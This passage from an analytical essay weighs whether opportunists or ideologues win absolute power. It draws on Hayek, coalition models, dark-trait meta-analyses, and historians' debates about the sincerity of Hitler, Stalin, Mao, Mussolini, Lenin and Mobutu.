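Researchers have tested the theory mostly by looking at what governments spend and how long leaders last, which doesn't reveal their motives. Even these results are disputed. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone reanalysed the data in 2008 and found that most of the support for the theory disappeared once they controlled properly for democracy. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues then ran new tests and found that coalition size still mattered.

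### Hayek's argument about the worst people

Some people blamed the horrors of Nazi Germany on the accident that thugs had founded the regime, and thought that decent people could run a similar system decently. Hayek (1944), in *Why the Worst Get on Top*, a chapter of *The Road to Serfdom*, argues that any such system would come to favour the unscrupulous. The argument has seven main steps:

1. A dictator who wants to direct a whole society will soon have to choose between disregarding ordinary morals and failing.
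2. To impose his plan he needs a large group of supporters with similar values.
3. More educated and intelligent people have more varied views, so the largest group that agrees will have low moral and intellectual standards.
4. He can enlarge this group with gullible people who have no strong convictions and will accept any creed they hear loudly and often enough.
5. People agree more easily on hating an enemy than on any positive task, so he will give them an enemy.
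6. The leader alone decides the goals, so his assistants must have no ideals of their own that might interfere.
7. The regime needs people to spy, deceive and intimidate, so a readiness to do bad things becomes a way to win promotion, and people with scruples stay away.

The third step is the weakest. Educated people may disagree more about art or religion, but many still agreed on Nazism. Eight of the fifteen officials who met at Wannsee in January 1942 to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews had doctorates.

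The last two steps are stronger, and they don't depend on the third. Hayek quotes the economist Frank Knight, who thought people who disliked power were about as likely to run such a state as a tender-hearted person was to become the whipping-master on a slave plantation. Workers and employers both choose partly by what a job requires.

But these steps select for people without scruples, and zealots may lack them too. A man who thinks murder is wrong will refuse to run a concentration camp, but a careerist who doesn't care will accept, and so will a fanatic who considers the murders a duty. Heinrich Himmler, whom Hayek names among the regime's thugs, told SS officers in 1943 that they had carried out a hard task for their people and remained decent. Hayek recognises that cruelty can become a duty for someone who puts the community above the individual, and he compares the moral fervour of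 ordinary Nazis and Communists to that of the great religious movements. He denies this excuse only to those who guide the regime's policy.

The sixth step excludes an ideological assistant whose beliefs might conflict with the leader's orders, but not one who believes that the leader is always right. It also doesn't apply to the leader, who may have any goals he likes. Hayek's argument therefore applies more to successors than to founders. If an ideologue builds a regime and promotes people for their obedience and ruthlessness, one of them may inherit the regime without caring much about its doctrine.

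### Eliminating allies

A group that has seized a state still has to settle which of its members will keep power. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin model this struggle in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). In their model, each person has a fixed amount of power, such as the number of troops he commands. Any coalition with more than half of the total power can eliminate everyone else, and the survivors share the spoils in proportion to their power. Everyone therefore wants to belong to the smallest group he can survive in. Promises aren't binding, so before joining an alliance, each person has to consider whether his allies will turn on him next.

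If two people with powers of 5 and 6 rule together, the stronger has more than half of the combined 11, so he eliminates the weaker. The weaker foresees this and will never agree to rule with him.

Suppose three people have powers of 4, 5 and 6. None of them has more than half of the total of 15. Any two could eliminate the third, but the stronger of the two would then eliminate the weaker, so the weaker refuses to take part and all three survive. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin call such a group self-enforcing, because no part of it could eliminate the rest and then be safe from further betrayal.

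Suppose a fourth person with a power of 14 joins them. He is by far the strongest, but he has slightly less than half of the new total of 29. The other three, who have 15 between them, eliminate him. They know they can trust one another once he is gone, because each would be in danger if the group shrank further. If his power had been 16, he would have had a majority on his own and could have eliminated them instead.

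Soviet leaders did something similar after Stalin died in March 1953. Lavrenty Beria controlled the security police and frightened all his colleagues. They arrested him that June and had him shot in December.

Doctrine can prevent such an alliance. If the person with a power of 5 refuses on principle to work with the person with 6, nobody can remove the strongest man. All four stay in place, and the purist gets 5/29 of the spoils (17%) instead of 5/15 (33%). He may also be in danger later, because the strongest man needs only a little more power to eliminate everyone else.

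Everyone in this model is an opportunist who cares only about his own share, so the model can't show that opportunists beat believers. They also have perfect foresight, so no one becomes sole ruler unless he already has more than half of the power. But real politicians make mistakes. Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev helped Stalin isolate Trotsky in 1923 and 1924 because they feared Trotsky more, and then Stalin turned on them. An opportunist who looks less dangerous than he is therefore has a much better chance of absolute power than the model predicts.

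### Do dark traits help people gain power?

If ruthlessness and deceit help people rise, leaders should have more of the dark traits than other people. Psychologists have tested this many times, mostly on students and employees.

*Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2015) combined 18 samples with a total of 3,131 people. Many of the studies had strangers hold a discussion in a group without a leader, then asked who had led or seemed to have leadership potential. The average correlation between narcissism and emerging as a leader was 0.12, or 0.16 after a correction for imprecise measurement. With a correlation of 0.16, about 55% of the more narcissistic half of people would rank in the top half for emerging as a leader, compared with 45% of the less narcissistic half.

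Even this small effect may come mostly from extraversion rather than vanity. Narcissists tend to be extraverted (a correlation of 0.55), and extraverts tend to emerge as leaders (0.33). Multiplying the two correlations gives 0.18, so extraversion could account for all of the narcissists' advantage. The advantage also seemed to fade as people got to know the narcissists. It was 0.18 among people who had known each other for less than a week and 0.09 among those who had known each other longer, though the margins of error overlapped.

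The link with psychopathy is weak too. Landay, Harms and Credé (2019), in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?*, combined 92 samples and found that people with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders. Credé told Iowa State University (2018) that there was no evidence that psychopaths fill every executive suite. In an essay about the findings, Landay and Harms add that the tendency to become a leader appeared among men, that psychopathic leaders were slightly less effective, and that their employees strongly disliked them. According to *Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad*, a meta-analysis linked psychopathy to how many leadership positions people had held, but not to how their peers rated them as informal leaders. Psychopathic people may be better at getting appointed than at persuading equals to follow them.

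Machiavellianism, the tendency to manipulate and deceive others for one's own benefit, is the dark trait most like opportunism. The evidence on it is mixed. *Predicting Leader Emergence with Bright and Dark Traits* (2019) found that leaders were less Machiavellian than other people. PsyPost's *Massive psychology study reveals disturbing truths about Machiavellian leaders* describes a much larger analysis, of 163 samples with more than 500,000 participants, which found that organisations did not consistently reward or penalise Machiavellian leaders.

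The evidence that adaptability helps is stronger. Psychologists call adjusting one's behavior to suit the audience "self-monitoring". *Do Chameleons Lead Better?* (Lei, 2023) combined 55 samples totaling 9,029 people and found that self-monitors were more likely to emerge as leaders. This could favor opportunists, but a tactful believer can also be a good self-monitor.

A small correlation can still matter a great deal at the extreme. If the correlation of 0.16 held at every level of politics and both traits followed a bell curve, about 11% of the people who rose higher than all but one in a million would be among the most narcissistic 2.3% of the population. That is almost five times the normal rate, though nearly nine in ten top leaders would still fall outside that group. Nobody knows whether the correlation holds that far up. It could be much stronger where rivals kill one another, or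 weaker where a leader has to keep the trust of colleagues for decades.

Politicians are a closer comparison than students, but the data are thinner. *What is malevolence?*, an essay from October 2024, cites a study in which candidates for German state parliaments answered six questions about their own dark traits. They scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on a five-point scale, which is a large gap, especially since candidates have good reasons to hide such traits. But candidates differ from students in many other ways, and these ones were competing in peaceful elections.

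In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann name ten dictators who clearly showed malevolent traits, including Hitler, Stalin, Mao, Saddam Hussein and Pol Pot. They say only that malevolent people "might even be overrepresented" among business, military and political leaders, but they give good reasons to expect it among dictators. Narcissists and Machiavellians often crave power and fame, so more of them will seek it. Where there is no rule of law, anyone reluctant to murder or betray others is at a serious disadvantage. *What is malevolence?* adds that callousness and charm probably help people rise, while impulsiveness lands them in prison.

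A list of notorious dictators doesn't establish how common the traits are among all dictators, because people remember the worst ones best. One of the ten, Kim Jong-il, inherited his position, so his personality is weak evidence about who wins power in open competition. Power may also have made some of the others worse. Althaus and Baumann cite expert ratings that scored politicians with autocratic tendencies higher on dark traits than the average politician, but they note that the experts may have been biased. An expert who knows that a man has jailed his opponents will probably rate him as callous.

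The evidence modestly supports the idea that dark traits help people become leaders, and they plausibly help more in a violent struggle for a state. There is less support for the idea that opportunists beat ideologues. Stalin probably had strong dark traits, but as *What is malevolence?* points out, he also repeatedly risked prison and death for communism. Dark traits also seem to draw people towards extreme politics, so callous and vain people may be unusually common among would-be revolutionaries of both types.

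### Why people abandon a known cynic

A believer could reply that an opportunist's advantages depend on other people not knowing he is one, because nobody can safely rely on the promises of a man who breaks them whenever it benefits him.

In the example with powers of 4, 5 and 6, the person with 5 refused to join the person with 6 because he expected to be the next victim. Suppose the two share a doctrine, and everyone knows that the stronger would never turn on a fellow believer. They can then form an alliance that a known cynic with the same power could not, and safely eliminate the third person. This raises the stronger man's share of the spoils from 40% (6/15) to 55% (6/11).

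Followers who join a leader for rewards will leave him if someone else offers more. In May 1997 Dostum's deputy, Abdul Malik Pahlawan, defected to the Taliban, and Dostum had to flee the country. In Zaire, Mobutu Sese Seko had kept power since 1965 largely by letting officers and officials enrich themselves. When rebels backed by Rwanda and Uganda advanced on the capital in 1996 and 1997, his badly paid soldiers looted the towns and ran away, and he lost the country in about seven months.

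Keeping such followers can become expensive. Suppose a ruler pays each of 1,000 officers $50,000 a year, and a rival offers them $70,000. A cynic would have to find another $20 million a year to keep them all. If each officer would give up $25,000 a year to serve a cause they believe in, an ideologue who leads that cause can keep them without paying more.

A ruler who can't trust his subordinates may also have to appoint less competent ones. Egorov and Sonin's *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (2026) surveys research on why dictators give jobs that require competence to political loyalists. A capable general is useful against the enemy but dangerous if he changes sides. Shared conviction could reduce this danger, although believers have betrayed leaders they considered traitors to the cause.

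An opportunist can respond by giving his supporters a way to punish him. The economist Roger Myerson argued in a 2008 article on the autocrat's credibility problem that a leader can attract supporters by letting them meet, share information and remove him together if he cheats any of them. They can then trust him without believing he is honest. But a leader whose supporters can remove him doesn't have absolute power. To get it, he has to destroy the arrangement that made them trust him, and they have good reason to watch for this.

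## Did rulers with absolute power believe what they preached?

Historians have argued for decades about whether Hitler, Stalin, Mao and Mussolini believed their own doctrines. The best evidence comes from sacrifices made before victory was likely, private records, and doctrinaire policies that hurt a ruler whose power was secure. Several of these rulers seem to have both believed their doctrines and loved power.

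### Hitler

The Oxford historian Alan Bullock published the first major scholarly biography of Hitler in 1952. He portrayed Hitler as an unprincipled opportunist who would say or do anything to get power. Bullock paid particular attention to the intrigues that made Hitler chancellor in 1933, and almost any politician looks unprincipled while making deals. According to The Daily Beast's *Ron Rosenbaum on Hitler, Hollywood and Quantifying Evil*, Bullock at first thought Hitler didn't even believe in his own antisemitism.

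Hugh Trevor-Roper, who had investigated Hitler's death for British intelligence, disagreed. In a 1953 essay that introduces *Hitler's Table Talk, 1941-1944* (2000), he argued that Hitler had a consistent, if repulsive, view of the world, and that the conquest of an eastern empire was central to it. A review in The Spectator (1962) quotes him challenging Bullock to explain how "a mere adventurer, a shifty scatter-brained charlatan" could have done what Hitler did. A sufficiently gifted cynic perhaps could have, but Trevor-Roper's better argument was that Hitler's aims in the 1920s matched what he did in 1941.

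In 1961 A. J. P. Taylor revived the view of Hitler as an opportunist in a book on the origins of the Second World War. By then Bullock was changing his mind. In *The War That Had To Be*, Bullock (1965) agreed with Taylor that Hitler had no timetable for aggression, that he improvised the annexation of Austria in haste, and that even in late August 1939 he had not finally decided to risk war. But Bullock now thought Hitler's career was remarkable for "his opportunism and his consistency". From his early speeches on, Hitler wanted one-party rule with himself as leader, the removal of Jews from German life, the recovery of the lands Germany lost in 1919, and expansion to the east. He took greater risks as Germany rearmed. In 1934, when Germany was weak, he disowned the Nazis who had murdered Austria's chancellor, but in 1938 he annexed Austria.

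The private evidence for Hitler's beliefs is weaker than Trevor-Roper suggested. The table talk consists of aides' notes on his monologues to subordinates, and the English edition was translated from a French version, not from the German. A better source is the book on foreign policy that Hitler dictated in 1928 and never published. It sets out the same plan for conquest in the east, though he presumably meant to publish it, so it isn't a private confession. The plan had hardly made him popular, since his party had just won only 800,000 votes.

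Hitler's conduct during the war is the strongest evidence that he believed what he preached. Bullock (1995), in *Personality and Power*, notes that Hitler refused to present himself as Ukraine's liberator from Stalin, and refused to seek a compromise peace that could have left him master of Europe. A ruler who cared only about power had good reason to try both. Hitler preached that Slavs were subhuman and that Germans should take their land, so he did neither. Overconfidence after his victory over France could explain why he attacked the Soviet Union in 1941, but not why he kept to these policies after his defeat at Stalingrad. In mid-1944, with the Red Army advancing and German industry short of workers, his regime deported more than 400,000 Jews from Hungary and killed most of them on arrival at Auschwitz. The day before he killed himself, he dictated a testament in which he told Germans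 to uphold the racial laws.

Hitler's early career fits this pattern less well. In the spring of 1919, fellow soldiers in Munich elected him as a representative while revolutionary socialists governed the city, and he did nothing to resist them. That September, in a letter an army superior had asked him to write, he argued that Germany must remove its Jews altogether. He may have hidden his views in the spring or not yet formed them.

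Even after he changed his mind, Bullock did not think Hitler wanted power simply for the sake of a doctrine. In his later account, both Hitler and Stalin had "a passion - a need - to dominate" and believed they were men of destiny. He quotes Nietzsche's remark that great deceivers come to believe in themselves while deceiving others. If this is true of Hitler, he may have become a believer partly by performing as one, and historians may not need to choose between calling him an actor and calling him sincere.

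Most historians have moved away from Alan Bullock's 1952 portrait of Hitler. The historian John Lukacs considered it rather one-dimensional, according to a review in The New York Review of Books. Richard Evans, in *Hitler and the origins of the war, 1919-1939*, points to accumulated evidence of Hitler's far-reaching plans for an empire in eastern Europe. Ian Kershaw, in *The Crises of 1938*, writes that historians now generally, though not universally, accept some clear conclusions about Hitler and the approach to war. They still disagree about what he believed. For example, the Henry Jackson Society's *Hitler*, a published talk, puts Britain and America at the centre of his fears, while older accounts put the Soviet Union there.

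### Stalin

In his autobiography of 1930, Leon Trotsky recalled calling Stalin the party's outstanding mediocrity. *The Revolution Betrayed*, which he finished in 1936, presents Stalin as the representative of a bureaucracy that had taken over the revolution for its own comfort. Trotsky had lost to Stalin, so he had a motive for thinking that his rival had no ideas, but many historians with no such grudge have agreed with him. Davies and Harris, in *Joseph Stalin*, write that Stalin is usually portrayed as a pragmatist who wanted power for its own sake and cited Marx cynically to justify it.

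After the Soviet archives opened, historians could check whether Stalin dropped Marxist language in private, as we would expect if he did not believe what he preached. Davies and Harris report that he used Marxist concepts even in his most intimate letters to his close associates Molotov and Kaganovich. The historian Ethan Pollock concludes that the Soviet Union did not keep "two sets of books" on ideology. J. Arch Getty, who worked on the party's secret files from the 1930s, came to the same conclusion, although he was not inclined to see a doctrine behind every decision and had earlier argued that Stalin often reacted to crises as they arose. Erik van Ree examined Stalin's library and found that the non-fiction was overwhelmingly Marxist and that Stalin kept annotating it until the end of his life.

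Stephen Kotkin, Stalin's biographer, makes the same argument in the Open Society Foundations' *Stalin/Putin* (2015). He thinks the most important discovery in the secret documents is that Communists talked in private much as they did in public. In closed meetings they argued about which peasants were kulaks, the better-off ones they saw as rural capitalists. They debated whether a peasant with three cows was a kulak, and whether he became one if he worked hard and acquired six.

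This evidence disproves the crudest version of the cynical view of Stalin, in which he mocked Marx in private, though he may have been performing for his colleagues too. In *Just like that*, a review of Kotkin's second volume, Fitzpatrick (2018) also warns that Stalin's public statements were often deliberately misleading and that his personal archive is "so beautifully crafted as to be a work of art".

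Kotkin has a stronger argument from the collectivisation of agriculture. In 1928, collective farms worked only 1% of the arable land. Alexei Rykov, the head of the government, also wanted socialism in the countryside, but warned that imposing it then would require mass violence and wreck the economic recovery. Stalin imposed it anyway, and more than half of the country's livestock was lost. By Kotkin's figures, five to seven million people died in the famine that followed. The upheaval also endangered Stalin's dictatorship. Kotkin observes that most regimes make deals with their most productive people, and he can't explain why the Soviet regime destroyed them unless its leaders were committed to ending capitalism.

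There are two main explanations for collectivisation other than Stalin's beliefs. Some historians have argued that he used it to defeat Rykov and his ally Nikolai Bukharin, the last obstacles to his personal rule. But he continued it through the famine of 1932–33, after Bukharin had lost his seat on the Politburo, the party's top committee, in November 1929 and Rykov had lost his in December 1930. The other explanation is that Stalin needed grain to feed the cities and to sell abroad for machinery, and could seize it more easily from collective farms. This must be partly true. Kotkin replies that collectivisation made no net contribution to industry, but Stalin may not have foreseen that. A better reply is that a government that wanted only grain could have taxed the best farmers heavily and left them on their land.

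Stalin also retreated from collectivization and then resumed it. In March 1930 he published an article that blamed local officials for going too far, and millions of households left the collective farms. Within about a year he was forcing peasants back in. A ruler who did not believe the doctrine would have had a good excuse to stop.

Stalin's early life is further evidence that he believed what he preached. Kotkin describes a model pupil who gave up the prospect of a respectable career for nearly 17 years of poverty, prison and exile. His only legal job was recording temperatures at an observatory in Tiflis. This life would not have looked like a sensible route to supreme power, although some people are drawn to danger and conspiracy for their own sake. Davies and Harris caution that Soviet officials manipulated and censored the sources on Stalin's youth more than most, and that the historian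 Alfred Rieber doubts his claim to have joined Marxist groups at fifteen.

Some of what Stalin did, such as the extreme Russian chauvinism of his last years, is hard to reconcile with Marxism. Van Ree finds precedents in Marx or Marx's followers for many of Stalin's other policies, including the strong state and socialism in one country. These precedents show how faithful Stalin was to Marxism, but they also show that Marxism could justify so many policies that its followers could obey it with very little sacrifice.

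### Mao

*Mao: The Unknown Story* (2005), by Jung Chang and Jon Halliday, portrays Mao as a cynic throughout. It describes him as a "lukewarm believer" in Marxism who used the revolution to gain power because he loved comfort, cruelty and domination. The book was a worldwide bestseller, but many specialists attacked it.

The political scientist Andrew Nathan, in the London Review of Books, objected that many of the sources in Jung Chang and Jon Halliday's biography of Mao could not be checked and that others did not support the claims attached to them. For example, Chang and Halliday say that Mao amassed a private fortune in the early 1930s, which would be good evidence of opportunism. One source they cite describes him ordering his brother, who ran the Communists' state bank, to distribute money from a secret treasury to army units. According to another, the brother helped hide the army's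 money in a cave. Neither describes a private fortune. In their published reply, Chang and Halliday answer ten of Nathan's criticisms, but not this one.

Nathan also thought that Chang and Halliday were wrong to take Mao's notorious remarks about famine and nuclear war literally, when he might have been joking or bluffing. They replied that the remarks represented his actual policies, which killed tens of millions of people. Nathan answered that Mao had also said many beautiful and idealistic things, which they did not treat as evidence of what he thought.

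Nathan is right that a biographer can't accept a subject's statements only when they sound wicked. A related criticism, in an overview published by the Association for Asian Studies, is that Chang and Halliday use facts to illustrate the position they started from instead of arguing for it. But they are right to compare Mao's words with his policies, and the same method can be applied to his Marxism.

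Mao passes the test of early sacrifice. He attended the Chinese Communist Party's founding congress in 1921, when it had about fifty members and no prospect of governing. He spent over two decades in a war that killed two of his brothers, and a Nationalist warlord executed his wife Yang Kaihui in 1930. Even if Chang and Halliday are right that he treated his family badly, an ambitious young man could have chosen a far safer career. He had also held posts in the Nationalist party during its alliance with the Communists, and many opportunists would have stayed with the stronger side when the alliance broke down in 1927.

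Mao's conduct in power is harder to interpret. In the Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, he forced peasants into huge communes. When his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the results in 1959, Mao purged him and renewed the campaign, and the famine became far worse. Mao might have done this because he believed in the communes, or because he cared only about power and admitting a mistake would have weakened him.

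The Cultural Revolution, which Mao launched in 1966, is better evidence that he believed what he preached. It served his power by removing colleagues who had sidelined him after the famine, above all the head of state, Liu Shaoqi. But Liu had lost his place as Mao's deputy by August 1966, and Mao went on encouraging attacks on the party's own officials long afterwards. By 1967, rival groups were fighting in the streets and the army had to restore order. Since Liu was already beaten, Mao's explanation, that the party was producing a new ruling class, accounts for his taking this risk better than rivalry alone. He may also have enjoyed the chaos, or misjudged how far it would go.

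Later biographers have had better sources. ChinaFile's *Who Was Mao Zedong?* describes how Alexander Pantsov and Steven Levine drew on extensive Soviet files for a biography subtitled *The Real Story*. They present Mao as a committed Communist who was loyal to Stalin until Stalin died. Mao was probably a sincere revolutionary who also strongly desired personal power, and the available evidence can't establish whether the revolution or power mattered more to him.

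### Mussolini

Mussolini was a leading Italian socialist who called patriotism a fiction and went to prison in 1911 for opposing a colonial war. He then founded a nationalist movement that conquered colonies. The political scientist A. James Gregor and the historian Denis Mack Smith disagreed about whether conviction played any part in this change.

Gregor argued in several books that fascism was a coherent ideology. He traced it to revolutionary syndicalists, who wanted organised workers to hold power. Some of them came to see the nation as the main force for change. Gregor believed that Mussolini had absorbed these ideas before the First World War and spent his life trying to modernise a backward country, and that the changes that looked like betrayals were tactical.

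Mack Smith, reviewing Gregor in The New York Review of Books in May 1980, called Mussolini an "intellectual magpie" who picked up ideas, used them and threw them away. In September 1914 Mussolini dismissed as nonsense the idea that Italy should enter the war to bring down capitalism. Within weeks he was demanding that it do so to bring about a proletarian revolution. In 1919 he opposed dictatorship, censorship and a political police, but he later introduced all three. Mack Smith thought it almost impossible to tell Mussolini's genuine opinions from his tactical ones, and thought one could just as easily argue that he had no lasting opinions.

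Several scholars continued the argument that November in letters to The New York Review of Books. Gregor replied that Italy's socialist intellectuals had regarded Mussolini as one of their best minds, and that the Marxist thinker Antonio Gramsci had once called himself a follower. Anthony James Joes asked why a mere poseur would give up his party and his job to campaign for entry into the war. This is a fair question, because Mussolini was then one of the party's most powerful figures and edited its newspaper. But he founded a new daily within about a month, with money from Italian industrialists and later from the French government, so he didn't sacrifice as much as Joes suggests.

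Mussolini's changes of position after 1919 look more like opportunism. In that year's election, his candidates ran on a programme that still included many left-wing demands, and won no seats. He then moved sharply to the right, where landowners and employers wanted protection from the socialists. He dropped his opposition to the monarchy shortly before the king made him prime minister in 1922. He had been an atheist since his youth, but he signed a treaty with the Pope in 1929.

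Mack Smith may have gone too far in denying that Mussolini had any lasting belief. Mack Smith himself blamed Italy's ruin on fascism's "dogmatic belief in the positive desirability of war", and Mussolini seems to have shared that belief in private. His son-in-law and foreign minister, Galeazzo Ciano, recorded in his diary that on Christmas Eve 1940 Mussolini welcomed the snow because cold would improve the Italian race. Mussolini had no need to persuade the public when talking to Ciano. But a taste for war and hardness is more like a temperament than a doctrine, and it fits many political programmes.

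Another correspondent, the historian David Roberts, agreed with Mack Smith that Mussolini was essentially a tactician and with Gregor that syndicalist ideas were central to fascism. A movement can therefore have many sincere thinkers and a leader who uses them. Mussolini compared intellectuals to street organs that he could make play for a few coins.

Mussolini also never had absolute power as defined here. In July 1943 the Fascist Grand Council voted against him, and the king dismissed him and had him arrested. His career is evidence that an opportunist can become a dictator, but not that one can win absolute power.

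### Mobutu as a control

These tests would be useless if they classified every dictator as a believer. Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled the Congo from 1965 to 1997, is a good control because observers widely regard him as a man who wanted power and money.

Mobutu had a doctrine, at least officially. Under his "authenticity" campaign, which was supposed to free the country from colonial culture, he renamed it Zaire in 1971 and required citizens to replace their Christian names with African ones. Men had to give up suits and ties for a collarless jacket. The ruling party taught the president's thoughts as a creed called Mobutism.

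He had made no comparable sacrifice for his doctrine. He rose through the army and politics in the confusion after independence in 1960, and was already commander of the army when he seized power with Western support. The doctrine came afterwards, and most of it required little of him personally while casting him as the father of the nation.

In 1973 Mobutu's government took over thousands of foreign-owned farms and businesses in the name of economic independence, and gave many of them to officials and political allies. The policy badly damaged the economy, as Stalin's collectivisation had, but Mobutu soon gave up where Stalin had not, and by 1976 he was inviting the foreign owners back. In a speech that year he told officials that if they stole, they should do it cleverly and a little at a time. He built palaces in his home village of Gbadolite, and a runway long enough for Concorde.

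The tests distinguish Stalin from Mobutu, as they should. When a doctrinaire policy became dangerous, Stalin retreated briefly and then resumed it, while Mobutu reversed it. Mobutu may still have meant some of what he said about African pride, since a man can take bribes and also resent colonialism. A single control is also weak evidence that the tests work. Mobutu was chosen because he looked so unideological, so the tests might still fail to identify a subtler opportunist who lived plainly and kept his thoughts to himself.

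### Lenin and the flexible ideologue

Vladimir Lenin is the clearest example of a tactically flexible ideologue. He had been a revolutionary for about thirty years when he took power, and spent much of that time in Siberian exile or abroad. In January 1917 he told an audience in Zurich that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the coming revolution. Someone who wanted power mainly for himself would have had little reason to continue after years of exile and with such uncertain prospects.

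Lenin explained his attitude to compromise in *"Left-Wing" Communism: An Infantile Disorder* (1920), a pamphlet against Communists who refused to make deals, to stand for parliament or to work in moderate trade unions. He compared a man who gives armed bandits his money, papers, revolver and car when they stop him with a man who joins them to share the loot. Both have compromised, he wrote, but only the second is an accomplice. He judged a compromise by whether it strengthened or weakened the workers' ability to fight and win. This test rules out very little in advance, because the leader usually decides what will strengthen the workers.

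The bandits in the example were the Germans, who demanded huge territories in early 1918 in return for peace. Bukharin and other Left Communists wanted to fight a revolutionary war instead, and some of them said it would be right to risk losing Soviet power for world revolution. Lenin replied that the army could not fight, and threatened to resign. The party's Central Committee accepted the terms by seven votes to four, with four abstentions. Under the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk, signed that March, Russia gave up territory containing roughly a third of the old empire's population. Germany lost the war in November, and Lenin's government cancelled the treaty.

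The Left Communists were closer to pure ideologues than Lenin was, since they were prepared to lose the state for the doctrine, and might well have lost the state if they had won the vote. But an opportunist in Lenin's place would also have accepted the treaty, because a German occupation would have ended his rule. Lenin's acceptance of it is therefore strong evidence that he was flexible, but almost no evidence that he was an ideologue.

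The war with Poland in 1920 is better evidence of Lenin's beliefs, because he took a serious risk to spread Communism and gave that reason in private. After the Red Army had driven Polish troops out of Ukraine, Britain proposed an armistice along a frontier that would have left him secure in most of what he held. He sent the army on towards Warsaw, hoping to make Poland Communist and bring the revolution to Germany, but the Poles routed it. In a closed speech to party members that September, he said the aim had been to help spread Soviet rule.

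In March 1921, facing peasant revolts and a mutiny at the Kronstadt naval base, Lenin introduced the New Economic Policy. Peasants could sell what remained of their harvest after tax, and private traders could operate legally, while the state kept heavy industry and the banks. *Stephen Kotkin on Stalinism as (Mostly) Politics & (Lessly) Psychopathology* (DeLong, 2025) summarises Kotkin's view that the Bolsheviks repeatedly undermined this market because they still intended to abolish capitalism, down to the village blacksmith. According to Kotkin, the party's leaders argued in the 1920s about when to end private farming, not whether to. He found only one partial exception in the Central Committee, the finance minister Grigori Sokolnikov.

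The policy ended several years after Lenin's death in 1924, so it is stronger evidence that the party kept its goal than that Lenin did. In his last articles Lenin stressed cooperatives and gradual education, and Bukharin thought he had come to favour a long, peaceful transition. Lenin might have changed his goal as well as his methods if he had lived.

Private documents also complicate the picture of Lenin as a selfless believer. A New York Review of Books review of documents on Lenin and Stalin reports that Soviet officials were still withholding 3,714 Lenin documents in 1990 because they made him or the Soviet cause look bad. The documents in the new collection show his ruthlessness, closed mind and drive to power more clearly than before. An ideologue could have the same drive if he wanted power for the revolution, but Lenin rarely separated power from the revolution.

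### The Nazi–Soviet pact

In August 1939 Hitler and Stalin signed a non-aggression pact and secretly divided eastern Europe between them. Each had spent years denouncing the other's ideology. Bullock observes that only leaders who were completely sure of their power could have reversed themselves so openly.

Hitler used his pact with Stalin to delay war with the Soviet Union while he defeated Poland and France. He began planning to attack the Soviet Union in July 1940 and invaded in June 1941, although Stalin was sending him large amounts of food and raw materials. An opportunist might have kept the peace to protect those supplies, at least until the war with Britain was over.

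Stalin's motives for the pact are less clear. He gained territory larger than France and kept out of the war for almost two years, which any Russian ruler might have wanted. In an interview published by the Hoover Institution, Kotkin argues that Stalin also wanted to divide Germany from the rest of the capitalist world. Marxists expected capitalist states to fight one another, so he could regard the pact as good Leninism. But he could probably have described almost any agreement with Germany this way, so his treatment of the new territory is better evidence of what he believed. His officials nationalised businesses, broke up estates and began to collectivise farms, when a conqueror interested only in land and revenue could have left the local economy alone and taxed it.

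### What would count against a flexible ideologue?

The idea of a flexible ideologue fits Lenin, Stalin and Hitler better than either pure type. A rigid believer would have refused Brest-Litovsk or the Nazi-Soviet pact, and a pure opportunist would have had little reason to march on Warsaw in 1920 or to treat Ukrainians so brutally in 1943. But the idea could be made to fit any ruler's behavior, because even one who breaks with his doctrine can be called a flexible believer in it.

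An invented example shows how to avoid this. Suppose a ruler is equally likely to be a rigid ideologue, a flexible one or an opportunist. He signs a pact with his doctrine's worst enemy. Later, when his power is secure, he has a chance to carry out a policy that his doctrine demands but that would endanger his rule.

| | Rigid ideologue | Flexible ideologue | Opportunist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that he would sign the pact | 10% | 60% | 60% |
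| Chance that he would carry out the policy | 60% | 50% | 10% |
| Probability of each type after the pact | 8% | 46% | 46% |
| After the pact, if he carries out the policy | 14% | 71% | 14% |
| After the pact, if he does not | 5% | 34% | 61% |

The pact nearly rules out the rigid ideologue but does not distinguish between the other two types, whereas the later policy does. If the ruler passes up his chance, he is less likely to be a flexible ideologue, so his conduct can count against that explanation. But a sympathetic biographer may treat every missed chance as another clever delay, which amounts to changing the second row of the table after seeing what happened.

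Several findings should therefore count heavily against the claim that a ruler had fixed ends:

- he had a safe opportunity to carry out his doctrine and ignored it;
- he replaced the goal itself when another became more profitable;
- nobody can identify the goal from anything he said before the events it is supposed to explain;
- he would apparently have accepted any compromise that left him in power.

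Mussolini fails on the second point because he gave up the workers' revolution for nationalism and then allied himself with the rich. Niyazov and Karimov, the Soviet officials who became nationalist presidents when the Soviet Union collapsed, also fail on it. Mobutu fails on most of the points. Hitler passes most clearly, because he had described the conquest of the east in print about fifteen years before he attempted it. A writer in The Spectator (1988) said that his tactics might change but "the essential programme did not".

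The evidence that Stalin and Mao believed what they preached is less decisive. Their doctrine was much vaguer about what a government should do, which made it easier to stay faithful to. The best evidence is that they abolished private farming, because the party had stated that goal in advance and pursuing it endangered them. Their purges are much weaker evidence, since either a believer who saw class enemies everywhere or a tyrant who saw rivals everywhere might have carried them out.

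A ruler who passes every test of sincere belief may still have wanted power mainly for himself. Bullock describes Stalin as believing that only he knew how to rule Russia. Historians can be fairly confident that Hitler, Stalin and Lenin believed much of what they preached, but less confident that any of them would have given up power to advance those beliefs.

### Famous rulers are a biased sample

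Historians have argued so much about these men because they changed hundreds of millions of lives. Rulers who try to remake a society or conquer a continent become famous more often than those who only want to stay rich and in office. Suppose 50 people have held absolute power, 10 of them ideologues and 40 opportunists. If 6 of the ideologues and 4 of the opportunists became world-famous, ideologues would make up 60% of the famous rulers but only 20% of all rulers.

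Rafael Trujillo controlled the Dominican Republic from 1930 until his assassination in 1961, and he and his family came to own a large part of its economy. Gnassingbé Eyadéma ruled Togo from 1967 until he died in 2005. Scholars have no major dispute about either man's doctrines, and most people outside their regions have never heard of either man.

The surviving records add to the bias. Communist parties kept minutes of their debates about doctrine, so historians can compare what their leaders said in public and in private. A ruler like Mobutu had far less reason to hold such debates, let alone record them.

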